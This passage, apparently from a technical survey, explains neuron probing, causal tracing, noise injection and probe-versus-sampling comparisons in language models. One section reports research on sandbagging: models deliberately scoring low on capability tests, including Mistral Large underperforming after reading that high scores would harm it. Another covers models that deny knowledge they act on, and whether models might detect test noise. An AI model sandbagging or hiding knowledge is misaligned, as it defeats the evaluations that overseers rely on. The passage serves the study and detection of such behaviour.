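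Training raises the bound by adjusting both the probe's weights and q. Stańczak and colleagues got slightly better results when they multiplied the entropy term by 0.01, which loosens the bound and weakens the pressure on q to spread its draws widely.

The average over q still covers too many sets, so they estimate it from five random draws at each step. For the probe's weights, they average the ordinary gradient over the five sets. For q they need another method, because a neuron is either in the set or not, and there is no gradient through a yes-or-no draw. They use REINFORCE, a 1992 technique from reinforcement learning, which multiplies two quantities for each draw:

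log p(y|h, C) × gradient of log q(C)

The first factor is never positive, so every draw lowers the chance of drawing the same set again. The chance falls more for sets that predict badly, so over many draws q shifts towards sets that predict well.

### Poisson and conditional Poisson sampling

Stańczak and colleagues tried two forms of q, both borrowed from survey statistics. In Poisson sampling, each neuron has a positive weight w and enters the set independently with probability w/(1 + w). Three neurons with weights 3, 1 and 1/3 have inclusion chances of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The chance of drawing exactly the first two is

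0.75 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.28

and the average set contains 1.5 neurons.

Conditional Poisson sampling first draws the size of the set, with every size equally likely. It then draws a set of that size with probability proportional to the product of its neurons' weights. For sets of two, the products are 3 for the first and second neurons, 1 for the first and third, and 1/3 for the second and third. The first pair's chance of being drawn is 3/(3 + 1 + 1/3) = 0.69 if the size is two, and 0.23 overall.

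The two methods differ most for small sets. If all 768 neurons had a 0.5 chance of being included, Poisson samples would contain 384 neurons on average, with a standard deviation of 14, and the probe would almost never train on a set of 10. Conditional Poisson sampling draws sets of 10 as often as sets of 400. It takes more computation, and Stańczak and colleagues recommend Poisson sampling for large studies.

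After training the probe, the researchers use it to run the greedy search. The search still tests 37,175 sets, but each test takes only one pass over the validation data. For English number (singular or plural), the Poisson probe took minutes at most, while retraining for every set took hours.

### Results on multilingual BERT

Stańczak and colleagues tested the probes on 29 combinations of language and grammatical attribute, such as Arabic case and Polish gender, using the hidden states of multilingual BERT. For each set size, they drew 100 random sets of neurons. The table gives the average normalised mutual information, which is the estimated mutual information divided by the entropy of the attribute. A score of 1 means the neurons remove all uncertainty about the attribute.

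| Visible neurons | Conditional Poisson | Poisson | Linear baseline | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04 | −0.18 | −0.28 | −0.15 |
| 50 | 0.18 | 0.03 | −0.18 | −1.20 |
| 100 | 0.31 | 0.22 | −0.06 | −3.97 |
| 250 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.24 | −61.70 |
| 500 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.59 | −413.80 |
| 768 (all) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.78 | −1067.08 |

True mutual information can't be negative. A negative estimate means that the probe's probabilities were worse than simply stating how common each value is.

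The conditional Poisson probe beat the linear baseline in at least 98% of comparisons at every set size from 10 to 500 neurons. But the linear baseline was trained on all 768 neurons and tested with most of them set to zero, so part of the gap comes from the same training mismatch seen in Dalvi and colleagues' figures. When every neuron is visible, there is no mismatch and the linear baseline does better.

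A fairer comparison is with linear probes retrained for every set, which Stańczak and colleagues had the resources to do for only six attributes. Those probes scored 0.10 with 10 neurons, 0.52 with 100 and 0.81 with 768. The conditional Poisson probe scored 0.04, 0.35 and 0.74 on the same attributes. Random sets therefore didn't reveal anything that ordinary linear probes would miss. They approximated the results of thousands of ordinary linear probes with less computation, but somewhat less well.

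The approximation loses accuracy because the probe uses the same weights for every set of neurons. If two neurons carry the same signal, each needs only half the weight when both are visible, but the full weight when the other is missing. A nonlinear probe can partly adjust for missing neurons, which may be why hidden layers helped a little. On a selection of attributes, one hidden layer raised the conditional Poisson probe's score at 100 neurons from 0.35 to 0.43, and a second raised it only to 0.44.

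The Gaussian probe's large negative scores make it look worse than it is, because a few very bad cases dominate the average. It beat the conditional Poisson probe in half of the comparisons at 10 neurons and in 30% at 100. It was also more accurate at every size up to 250. At 100 neurons, its accuracy was 84%, against 78% for the conditional Poisson probe. Its problem is overconfidence, which sharply lowers the mutual information estimate but doesn't affect accuracy. A researcher looking for a few informative neurons might reasonably choose the Gaussian probe. When Stańczak and colleagues used greedy search instead of random sets, the Gaussian probe did about as well as the conditional Poisson probe with few neurons, and much worse with many.

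### Do languages share neurons?

The Poisson probe made larger surveys practical. In *Same Neurons, Different Languages*, Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues (2022) applied it to 43 languages, 14 grammatical categories and three multilingual models. They kept the vocabularies of the training and test data separate so the probe couldn't succeed by memorising words. For each language and category, they selected the 50 most informative neurons in the last layer and compared the selections between languages.

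On average, two languages shared about 20% of their 50 neurons, compared with about 6.5% for two random selections from 768 neurons. The overlap varied widely between categories. In multilingual BERT, it was statistically significant in 40% of language pairs for number, but in none of the 105 pairs for mood. Closely related languages tended to share more neurons, as did languages with more training text.

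The amount of overlap also depends on how researchers choose the neurons. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, ranked neurons by how much their average value differs between, say, singular and plural words. They call this "Probeless" because it needs no classifier. With this ranking, Spanish and French shared 70 of their top 100 neurons for grammatical number in a middle layer of multilingual BERT, compared with 13 expected by chance. Rankings from the Gaussian probe rarely agreed across languages. Low overlap between two languages may therefore reflect an inconsistent ranking, even if the model represents both languages in the same way.

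### Random gates on the network's weights

In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) search for a subnetwork of BERT that performs a task such as part-of-speech tagging. The subnetwork is a copy of BERT with some weights set to zero. The remaining weights keep their original values, and only a simple output layer is new.

Each weight, or group of weights, gets a gate Z between 0 and 1 that multiplies it. During training the gate is random:

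1. Draw U uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Calculate S = sigmoid((log(U/(1 − U)) + θ)/β), where θ is learned and β controls how sharply S tends towards 0 or 1.
3. Stretch S slightly and clip it: Z = min(1, max(0, 1.2S − 0.1)).

Clipping makes some gates exactly 0 or 1. With β = 1 and θ = 0, a gate is fully closed 8% of the time, fully open 8% of the time, and partly open the rest of the time. With θ = 3, it is fully open 65% of the time and fully closed only 0.5% of the time. Once U is drawn, Z changes smoothly with θ over most of its range, so ordinary gradient descent works without REINFORCE. A penalty on the chance that a gate isn't closed favours small subnetworks. After training, the gates become fixed. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025), which reuses the method, rounds each gate to 0 or 1 at a threshold.

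Cao and colleagues compared this method with a nonlinear probe that has one hidden layer. They tested both methods on trained BERT, on BERT with random layers above its trained word vectors, and on BERT with all its weights random. The scores are percentages, with accuracy used for part-of-speech tagging and similar measures for the other tasks.

| Task | Probe | Trained | Random layers | All random |
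|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tags | Subnetwork | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| | Nonlinear | 90.3 | 86.5 | 69.2 |
| Grammatical links between words | Subnetwork | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| | Nonlinear | 76.7 | 54.1 | 42.8 |
| Names of people, places and organisations | Subnetwork | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |
| | Nonlinear | 84.8 | 69.4 | 53.3 |

On trained BERT, the subnetwork probe did clearly better than the nonlinear probe, especially on grammatical links. Cao and colleagues also say it is worse at learning tasks by itself, which is an advantage in a probe, but their table only partly supports this. On parts of speech, it scored higher than the nonlinear probe on both random networks. It scored much lower only on names in a fully random network.

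Closing gates is a limited form of training. Cao and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which masks alone adapted an image classifier to new tasks. A subnetwork that tags words correctly might therefore not correspond to anything BERT computes when all its weights are active.

They also measured each probe's complexity in bits, as Voita and Titov do, but with a simpler code. A gate that is either open or closed takes one bit to describe. With a single gate for each of BERT's 72 blocks of weights, the subnetwork probe used only 72 bits and still did well on parts of speech and grammatical links. The nonlinear probe's scores dropped sharply at around 20,000 bits. These totals understate the complexity of both probes because they leave out the output layer, which also learns from the labels.

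The open gates show roughly where the network stores each kind of information. In trained BERT, the subnetworks for parts of speech kept more of their weights in the early layers, those for grammatical links kept more in later layers, and those for names kept more in still later ones. Earlier studies had found the same order by fitting a probe to every layer. In the version with random layers, the remaining weights were spread evenly across the layers, so the order comes from BERT's training, not from the search for subnetworks.

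Later methods use random masks to study what the network itself depends on. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) splits a network's weights into components and looks for the smallest set needed to compute the output for a given input. In a newer version, described in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), a component with importance 1 always stays fully active, while one with importance 0 can have its mask set anywhere between 0 and 1. If the output stays the same whatever masks the unimportant components receive, the network didn't depend on them for that input. This method requires no labels, and it tests whether the network uses a component rather than whether a classifier can read it.

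Random gates can also be used in sparse autoencoders, which re-express a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. In the "TopK" version, only the k strongest features are active for each input, so a feature that never makes the top k gets no training signal and stays "dead". *Probabilistic TopK Sparse Autoencoder for Interpreting the Activations of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a random gate to each feature, using the same distribution as S above without the clipping. In tests on GPT-2 and Qwen3, this kept more features alive and gave better results than the baselines when few features were active. The size of a feature's coefficient also better indicated how confident one can be that the feature is present. The features are not chosen in advance, so researchers still have to work out what each one means.

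### Does the network use the neurons that a probe selects?

Antverg and Belinkov make two objections to choosing neurons with a probe. The first is that researchers usually judge a ranking by the accuracy of the probe that produced it, which confuses the quality of the ranking with the quality of the probe. Antverg and Belinkov combined linear and Gaussian probes with several rankings in 156 tests on multilingual BERT. In some of these tests, a Gaussian probe using random neurons, or even the ones ranked worst, was more accurate than a linear probe using its best neurons. In others, the linear probe had the same kind of advantage. The Gaussian probe was also less selective on control tasks, so part of its accuracy came from memorising words.

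The second objection is that the most informative neurons may not be the ones the network uses. Antverg and Belinkov tested this by changing the selected neurons and checking which word BERT then predicted. Setting neurons to zero told them little, because in most tests they could zero about 400 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in later layers, without affecting the output.

Shifting the neurons' values worked better than zeroing them. To change a word's tense, the researchers moved each selected neuron from its average value for one tense towards its average for the other, with larger steps for higher-ranked neurons. The change succeeded if the predicted word changed only in the intended way, for example from "makes" to "made". For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting 50 neurons from the Probeless ranking succeeded for 37% of words, while zeroing the same 50 succeeded for none.

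The rankings that did well in probing were not always the best here. The Gaussian ranking, which was the best for small sets in the probing tests, usually came last. For Spanish number in the last layer, the success rate levelled off at 40% with 80 neurons from the Probeless ranking, 23% with 150 from the linear ranking, and 16% with 140 from the Gaussian ranking.

However, this test favours the Probeless ranking because the intervention shifts each neuron in proportion to the difference between averages, and the ranking puts the neurons with the largest such difference first. The linear ranking still had a higher success rate for English tense in the last layer (51% against 46%), though it needed 60 neurons instead of 30. Antverg and Belinkov did not test the latent-variable probe, but the objection also applies to it because, like the Gaussian method, it chooses neurons by how well a probe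 predicts from them.

There may also be no single right set of neurons to find. Recent studies have reported small groups of "hallucination neurons" that indicate when a language model is making things up. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the analysis on Gemma 3 4B, which has 348,160 neurons of the relevant kind. They trained a linear probe with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. On trivia questions, the nine neurons with nonzero weights distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.81.

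Switching off those nine neurons lowered the model's accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%. Switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so only about one percentage point of the drop was specific to the selected neurons.

The probe's selection of neurons was unstable. Across three sets of questions, 19 of the 22 selected neurons were strongly correlated with neurons the probe left out. When Cavus and colleagues refitted the probe on random resamples of the data, two selections typically shared about half to two-thirds of their combined neurons. When they used a different penalty, which spreads weight over correlated neurons, at most a quarter of the originally selected neurons remained among the top-ranked.

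Random resampling exposed this problem, which a single linear probe would have hidden. The distribution q in a latent-variable probe also covers many sets of neurons at once, but Poisson sampling draws each neuron independently, so q can't represent the fact that either of two neurons is enough without the other. Conditional Poisson sampling doesn't solve this, because it controls only how many neurons it draws.

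## What does random noise inside a network reveal about its knowledge?

A linear probe only reads a hidden state, so it can't show that the network uses the information there. With noise injection, researchers disturb the network itself and see whether its answers change. This method doesn't require training a classifier, which could learn the task itself, but researchers usually have to know the right answers, and the test can only detect information that affects the output.

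### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching that uses noise, to find out where a language model retrieves a fact. Suppose a model has learned the invented fact that the Orvane Bridge is in Delmar. The researcher runs it three times on "The Orvane Bridge is in the city of":

1. In the clean run, the researcher stores every hidden state and records the probability of "Delmar", say 0.80.
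2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings of "Orvane Bridge", which are the lists of numbers that represent these tokens before the first layer. The model now has little information about which bridge the prompt means, and the probability falls to 0.10.
3. In the restored run, the researcher keeps the noise but puts back one clean hidden state, at one token and one layer. The later layers compute as usual from there, and the probability rises to 0.38.

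The total effect is the damage done by the noise, and the indirect effect is how much of it the restored state repairs:

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted) = 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted) = 0.38 − 0.10 = 0.28

Restoring the state repairs 0.28/0.70 = 40% of the damage. The researcher repeats the third run for every token and layer to map which states matter. The percentages can add up to more than 100%, because restoring a state also restores much of what later layers compute from it.

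Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 48 layers. They used noise with three times the standard deviation of the embeddings and averaged the results over ten random draws for each prompt. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%.

Restoring states at the last token of the prompt had a large effect in the final layers, as one would expect, since the model computes its answer there. The surprise was a second group of important states in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject ("Bridge" in the example). The average indirect effect there peaked at 8.7 percentage points, at layer 15. (An appendix gives a restored probability of 15.0%, which would make it 6.5 points.)

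To find out which part of the layer was responsible, they restored MLP and attention outputs separately. Restoring a single output made almost no difference, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for the MLPs and 1.6 for attention. They concluded that the middle MLP layers recall facts about a subject while the model processes the end of its name. There were exceptions, such as the location of Mitsubishi Electric, where the important word was the first one, "Mitsubishi".

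They then developed ROME, a method that replaces a fact by changing one weight matrix in an MLP layer. They used the tracing results to choose the layer. On a standard test, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

### Does the map depend on the noise?

When Meng and colleagues cut the noise's standard deviation to a third of its usual value, the total effect was so small that they could hardly measure indirect effects. Uniform noise between −3 and +3 standard deviations of the embeddings worked, but had smaller effects than the Gaussian noise. This makes sense, because the uniform noise has a standard deviation only 1.73 times that of the embeddings.

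Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, made a bigger change by replacing the noise with a different subject, such as "the Colosseum" for "the Eiffel Tower". They compared the two methods on 145 pairs of prompts. The effect of restoring MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was barely visible with swapped subjects. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped subjects.

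The difference can also go the other way. When GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, did addition and subtraction, swapping the numbers gave peaks up to four times as sharp as adding noise did. For multiplication, the two methods nearly agreed. So no simple correction would convert one kind of result into the other.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts some of the network's internal mechanisms as well as removing information, because the network was not trained on such inputs. They tested this on sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should continue with "Mary". GPT-2 small has attention heads, separate units within the attention layers, that copy the right name to the output. On normal prompts, these heads gave 58% of their attention to "Mary". When the researchers replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the heads worked normally and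 attended to "John" instead. When they added noise to the second "John", the heads divided their attention, with 26% on "Mary" and 21% on "John".

Zhang and Nanda then restored the earlier heads that normally direct this copying. On a scale where 1 means full recovery, recovery was 1.04 after the swap but only 0.49 after the noise. They call this evidence tentative and don't claim that results obtained with noise are illusory.

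The two methods may also disagree partly because they remove different information. Swapping in a prompt about the Colosseum preserves the information that the subject is a famous landmark in a European city, whereas strong noise removes that too. Restoring a state that contains only this general information could therefore make "Paris" more likely after noise but not after a swap.

Two other choices affect the map:

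- **The measure of success.** With noise, restoring states at the subject's last token had 1.74 times the effect of restoring those at its middle tokens when Zhang and Nanda measured the probability of the right answer. When they measured the logit difference, which is the gap between the model's raw scores for the right and wrong answers, the ratio was 0.77. The choice of measure decided which tokens seemed more important.
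- **The number of layers restored together.** Restoring five MLP layers at once had a peak effect 1.75 times as high as the sum of restoring them one by one. Single layers showed only a weak peak, so the original result is about groups of layers.

Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping tokens where possible and using noise when no suitable replacement exists.

### Does tracing show where to edit a fact?

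If causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact, edits should work best there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. They used ROME to replace each fact with a false one at several layers, and compared each edit's success with the tracing effect at that layer.

The tracing effect and editing success were almost unrelated. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

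Those percentages call for some caution because edits succeeded almost completely at every layer tested except the last, with average scores above 96%, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other measures of success, such as whether the edit carried over to rephrased prompts. In other editing tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, tracing never explained more than about another 3% of the variation. It explained the most when the editing task used the same noisy inputs as the tracing.

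Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that an edit at one layer can override information from others. Meng and colleagues had similarly conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact. If so, tracing can correctly identify which states carry a fact without identifying the best place to change it. The result therefore weakens the case for using tracing to guide edits more than the case for using it to test what the network uses.

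### Later uses of tracing

Researchers continued to use tracing to choose where to edit. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) applied it to a two-layer toy model, found larger effects in the first MLP layer, and made its edits there. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) extended tracing to Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer, and measured how well ROME worked at different layers.

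In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined tracing with a linear probe. They asked language models each question 32 times and trained the probe to predict the share of right answers from the last layer's hidden state. Then they corrupted the subject of a question, restored one state at a time, and recorded the probability of the right answer and the probe's output. The states that restored one mostly restored the other. This suggests that the information about confidence comes from the parts of the network that recall the fact, a link that the probe's accuracy alone could not have shown.

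There were exceptions here too. For "What is the owner of Google Street View?", restoring the state at "Google" made the right answer less likely but raised the probe's confidence.

Teplica and colleagues set the subject's embeddings to zero instead of adding noise, so their version of tracing involves no random draws, though zero isn't a neutral value either. In another experiment, they switched off random sets of attention and MLP layers and used linear regression to estimate each layer's contribution. Large models often still perform well without a single layer, so removing layers one at a time may show very little.

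### Noise as a test for hidden ability

Causal tracing starts with a fact the model expresses, but noise can also test for abilities a model has and doesn't show. "Sandbagging" means deliberately doing worse on a test than one could, and it matters because companies and governments use tests to judge how dangerous a model is. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) reasoned that random changes to the weights should rarely improve an honest model's score much, but in a sandbagging model they might disrupt whatever is holding the score down before they destroy the ability.

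They added Gaussian noise to the weights and raised its standard deviation from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001. Above 0.01, the models became incoherent. They repeated this with five random seeds and calculated

improvement ratio = best score with noise / score without noise

A model that scores 40% without noise and 60% at its best noise level has a ratio of 1.5. The tests covered school science, general knowledge, maths word problems and hazardous knowledge. In most cases the sandbagging model was an ordinary one with instructions to do badly. Two others were models that researchers had modified to hide an ability. Some of the results were:

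| Model | Test | Ratio, normal effort | Ratio, sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | School science | 1.03 | 1.97 |
| Llama-3-8B | Hazardous knowledge | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Llama-3-8B | Maths | 1.14 | 1.80 |
| Phi-3-small | Hazardous knowledge | 1.03 | 1.20 |
| Phi-3-medium | School science | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| DeepSeek Math 7B (modified) | Maths | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral Large | Maths | 1.08 | 1.52 |

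The sandbagging model had the higher ratio in every comparison, and the difference was statistically significant wherever there were enough runs to test it. A small decision tree that used only the ratio correctly classified about 96% of cases from models it hadn't seen in training. With one seed instead of five, its accuracy fell to about 85%.

The Mistral Large result is the most interesting because nobody told the model to do badly. It was given a document suggesting that a high score would have bad consequences for it, and it then got only 66.6% of 30 problems right. Two noisy versions of the model got all 30 right. This is unlikely to be luck. If each answer had an independent two-thirds chance of being right, a version would get a perfect score about five times in a million, and there were only about 500 noisy versions.

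The largest ratio in the table, 10.29 for Phi-3-medium, is weaker evidence than it looks. No score can exceed 100%, so the model must have scored less than 10% without noise. Random guessing on four-option questions gives about 25%, so noise that made the model answer at random would have produced a ratio above 2.5 without revealing any knowledge. The low score was itself a sign of knowledge, since a model can hardly do so much worse than guessing unless something in it distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. A rise on multiple-choice questions is convincing only if it goes well beyond the guessing rate. The maths problems don't have this difficulty because they don't offer a choice of answers.

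The method has other weaknesses:

- The ratio uses the best of many scores, so it tends to exceed 1 by chance. Llama-3-8B reached 1.14 on maths with normal effort, close to the 1.18 it reached on hazardous knowledge when sandbagging. A fixed threshold for all models and tests would be risky.
- The decision tree had the most trouble with Phi-3-small.
- Mistral Large is the only case without instructions or modification, and it was fragile. Deleting one phrase about monitoring from the prompt restored the model's full performance even without noise.
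- Harder tasks, such as software engineering, may depend on abilities that noise destroys more easily.

Tice and colleagues argue that noise has an advantage over linear probes because it can make a sandbagging model produce better answers, while a probe can only indicate that the model is sandbagging. They did not test the two methods on the same models, so it is unclear which detects sandbagging more reliably.

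Noise did much worse in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), which studied three kinds of model that act on a piece of information but deny having it when asked. A smaller language model acted as an auditor and had to guess the information. Adding noise to the activations was "largely ineffective", as was the simple baseline of sampling answers with more randomness than usual. The slight improvement came mostly from less coherent answers that happened to contain clues.

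Two methods that read the hidden states, a sparse autoencoder and the logit lens, helped the auditor more in two of the three settings. The logit lens applies the model's output layer to an earlier hidden state to see which tokens it makes most likely. In the third setting, all of these methods did poorly, probably because a model can refuse a direct question without retrieving the information.

The two studies differ in many ways, including where they added the noise, but it seems especially important that only Tice and colleagues had an answer key. They could create hundreds of damaged models and use the key to pick the best. When noise produces one revealing answer among many useless ones, an auditor without a key still has to recognise it.

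### Is noise a neutral disturbance?

*Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* tested whether eight language models could tell in which of two sentences their activations had been disturbed, either by Gaussian noise or by dropout, which sets random activations to zero and scales up the rest. At suitable strengths, every model answered correctly at least about 80% of the time, and most reached 100%. These results challenge the common assumption among researchers that random noise removes information without adding any.

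At the same strengths, the models still answered easy questions about the content of the sentences with at least 95% accuracy, so they weren't simply choosing the disturbed sentence whatever the question. For most models, the study also ruled out the possibility that they identified the disturbed sentence merely because it seemed less probable. Olmo 3.1, whose developers have released versions from each stage of training, already had some of the ability after the first stage, when it had only learned to predict text.

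Naming the type of disturbance was much harder. Without examples, only Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B became more accurate for both types as the disturbance grew stronger, and accuracy depended heavily on the words the models had to choose between. At the highest noise level, Qwen3-32B correctly chose "noise" over "dropout" only 14.5% of the time, but it chose "jitter" over "masking" 86.7% of the time. According to the study, a simple probe should easily distinguish the two disturbances using the activations. How a model connects the difference to the right word remains unexplained.

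This means that a corrupted run in causal tracing may contain a detectable sign of the corruption as well as less information about the subject. That fits Zhang and Nanda's finding that noise disrupts the heads that copy names. In sandbagging tests, a model might detect the noise and change its behaviour. The evidence for this is indirect, because the study disturbed the activations of one sentence and asked about it, whereas Tice and colleagues changed weights throughout the network and asked ordinary test questions. Neither study showed a model defeating a noise test.

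### Can noise improve a probe?

Noise might also help a probe by putting a network into states it would not otherwise reach. Cacioli (2026), in *K-Way Energy Probes for Metacognition Reduce to Softmax*, tested this on a small ten-class image classifier built as a predictive coding network, in which each layer predicts the state of the layer below. The network's "energy" combines the errors of these predictions with the error at the output.

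The energy probe sets the output to each class in turn, lets the other layers settle, and records the energy. It predicts the class with the lowest energy and uses the gap to the second lowest as a measure of confidence. Cacioli wanted to know whether this gap separates right predictions from wrong ones better than the softmax probabilities, which need only one ordinary pass through the network.

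Without noise, the states hardly moved while settling, so the probe had little to add to the softmax probabilities. Cacioli therefore tried Langevin dynamics, which adds noise at each of 50 steps:

new state = old state − step size × energy gradient + σ × random normal numbers

| Noise σ | Accuracy of the energy probe | AUROC of its confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.1% | 0.753 |
| 0.001 | 58.1% | 0.752 |
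| 0.01 | 56.7% | 0.736 |
| 0.1 | 28.6% | 0.573 |
| 1 | 10.2% | 0.509 |

The softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.829, so the probe was worse at every noise level and worst with the most noise. For σ = 0.1, Cacioli found that each number in the states moved by 0.56 on average, which is about what purely random drift would produce over 50 steps (0.8 × σ × sqrt(50)). This suggests that the noise overwhelmed the energy gradient, so the states wandered instead of exploring low-energy configurations.

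The experiment used a single training run of a network with 2.1 million parameters, tested on 1,280 images, and Cacioli presents the finding as a result for others to replicate. The finding doesn't rule out that noise could help in a network whose states move more while settling.

### What a rise, a fall or no change means

A fall in performance is the least informative result, because enough noise ruins any network. Suppose a hidden state has 1,600 numbers and a researcher adds noise with standard deviation σ to each. The total disturbance has a length of about sqrt(1,600) × σ = 40σ, but the typical shift along any one direction, such as the one a linear probe reads, is only σ. The network's answer may therefore change for reasons unrelated to that direction. A fall becomes useful when the researcher has a comparison, for instance from restoring one state, as in causal tracing, or from disturbing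 other parts of the network equally strongly.

If adding noise doesn't change the network's behavior, the noise may have been too weak, or the network may hold the same information elsewhere. In a sandbagging test, the model may have no hidden ability, or the noise may destroy the ability before it disrupts the sandbagging. A linear probe may still find the information in any of these cases, so a lack of change is not evidence that the network doesn't contain it.

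A *rise* in score is stronger evidence, because random noise is very unlikely to give a network a skill it lacked. The new score should be well above guessing and hold up on questions that the researcher didn't use to choose the best noise level. Even then, a rise shows only that the network could do better than it did. The original score may have been low because the model was sandbagging, or because it tended to put answers in the wrong format.

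## Do sampled answers miss knowledge that a linear probe finds?

Output sampling, unlike noise injection, does not change the network. It tests which facts a language model expresses by drawing many random answers and counting how many are right, while a linear probe tests which facts can be decoded from the model's activations. In some experiments, linear probes have identified right answers that the models almost never give. Researchers disagree about whether the models know these answers or the probes had an advantage in the comparison.

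### What 1,000 wrong answers show

Suppose a model answers a question wrongly in all 1,000 draws. If its chance of answering correctly on each draw is p, this happens with probability (1 − p)^1000, which is below 5% when p is above about 0.003. A researcher can therefore be 95% confident that the model answers correctly less than about 0.3% of the time, for this wording of the question and these sampling settings.

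A model may know a fact even if the correct answer never appears in its samples. An answer with a probability of 0.1% fails to appear in 1,000 draws 37% of the time, and for some questions 0.1% is high compared with the probabilities of other answers. When asked to name someone's spouse, for example, a model may spread its probability over thousands of names and still give the right one a higher probability than nearly all the others. The wording of the question matters too, as it did for the fictional capitals in the experiment by Jang, Kim and Lee.

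Drawing more samples can reveal answers the model rarely gives, but it is slow. If the chance of a right answer is 0.01%, a researcher needs about 30,000 draws for a 95% chance of seeing it once. The researcher can calculate the probability of a single wording directly by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, but most facts have many acceptable wordings.

### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

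Gekhman and colleagues compared a linear probe with the model's own probabilities by using both to rank the same candidate answers. For each question, they calculated

K = (correct-incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all correct-incorrect pairs)

K is 1 if every right answer ranks above every wrong one, and a random ranking gives 0.5 on average. One of their examples is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. These are the scores for Gemma-2-9B:

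| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of judging it correct | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈0 | ≈0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

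Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The model is more likely to generate "Volvo" than three of the wrong answers, but no more likely to generate "Volvo Buses" than any of them, so K is 3/8. When the researchers instead asked the model whether each answer was correct, it rated "Volvo Buses" above three wrong answers and "Volvo" above two, which gives 5/8. The probe ranked all eight pairs correctly, but K measures only the order of the answers. The probe gave both right answers a score below 0.5, so it would have rejected them as a yes-or-no classifier.

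The full study covered about 1,700 questions on four kinds of fact: who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product, and which record label represents a musician. Gekhman and colleagues chose these because the answers are hard to guess and easy to check. They tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, sampling 1,000 answers per question from each model. Another language model graded the answers, and in a manual check of 1,080 of its verdicts, more than 99% were correct.

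They trained the probe on 2,000 other questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. The model's most likely answer to each question was correct. Using questions whose answers the model probably knew made the probe more likely to learn how right answers differ from wrong ones, rather than how familiar questions differ from unfamiliar ones.

The probe had a higher average K than any output-based score in all 12 combinations of model and fact type. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of the best output-based score, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% for Gemma. These gaps are relative, so ranking 70% of pairs correctly instead of 50% would be a 40% gap. The best output-based score was always the one from asking the model to judge an answer, so even without a probe, models were better at recognising right answers than at producing them.

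In 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Gekhman and colleagues added the true answer to the candidates when the model hadn't produced it. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model had never given it. The figure drops to 7.2% when counting only cases where the model also gave the true answer a probability below 1%. Luck is unlikely to explain many of these cases. The reported totals imply that questions about spouses had more than 200 different candidates each on average, so a random ranking would rarely have put the true answer first.

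The probe was less useful for improving the models' answers. Averaged over the three models, the most likely answer was right for 21.2% of questions. Choosing the answer that the probe scored highest among 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%, compared with 22.0% for choosing the most common answer. When the candidates always included the true answer, the probe's highest-scoring answer was right for 32.0% of questions. The original samples contained a right answer for 44.3% of questions, but the probe scored a wrong one highest in nearly half of these. Some of those right answers may have been lucky guesses, as Gekhman and colleagues suggest, but the probe may also have missed knowledge that the samples contained.

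### Did the probe have an advantage?

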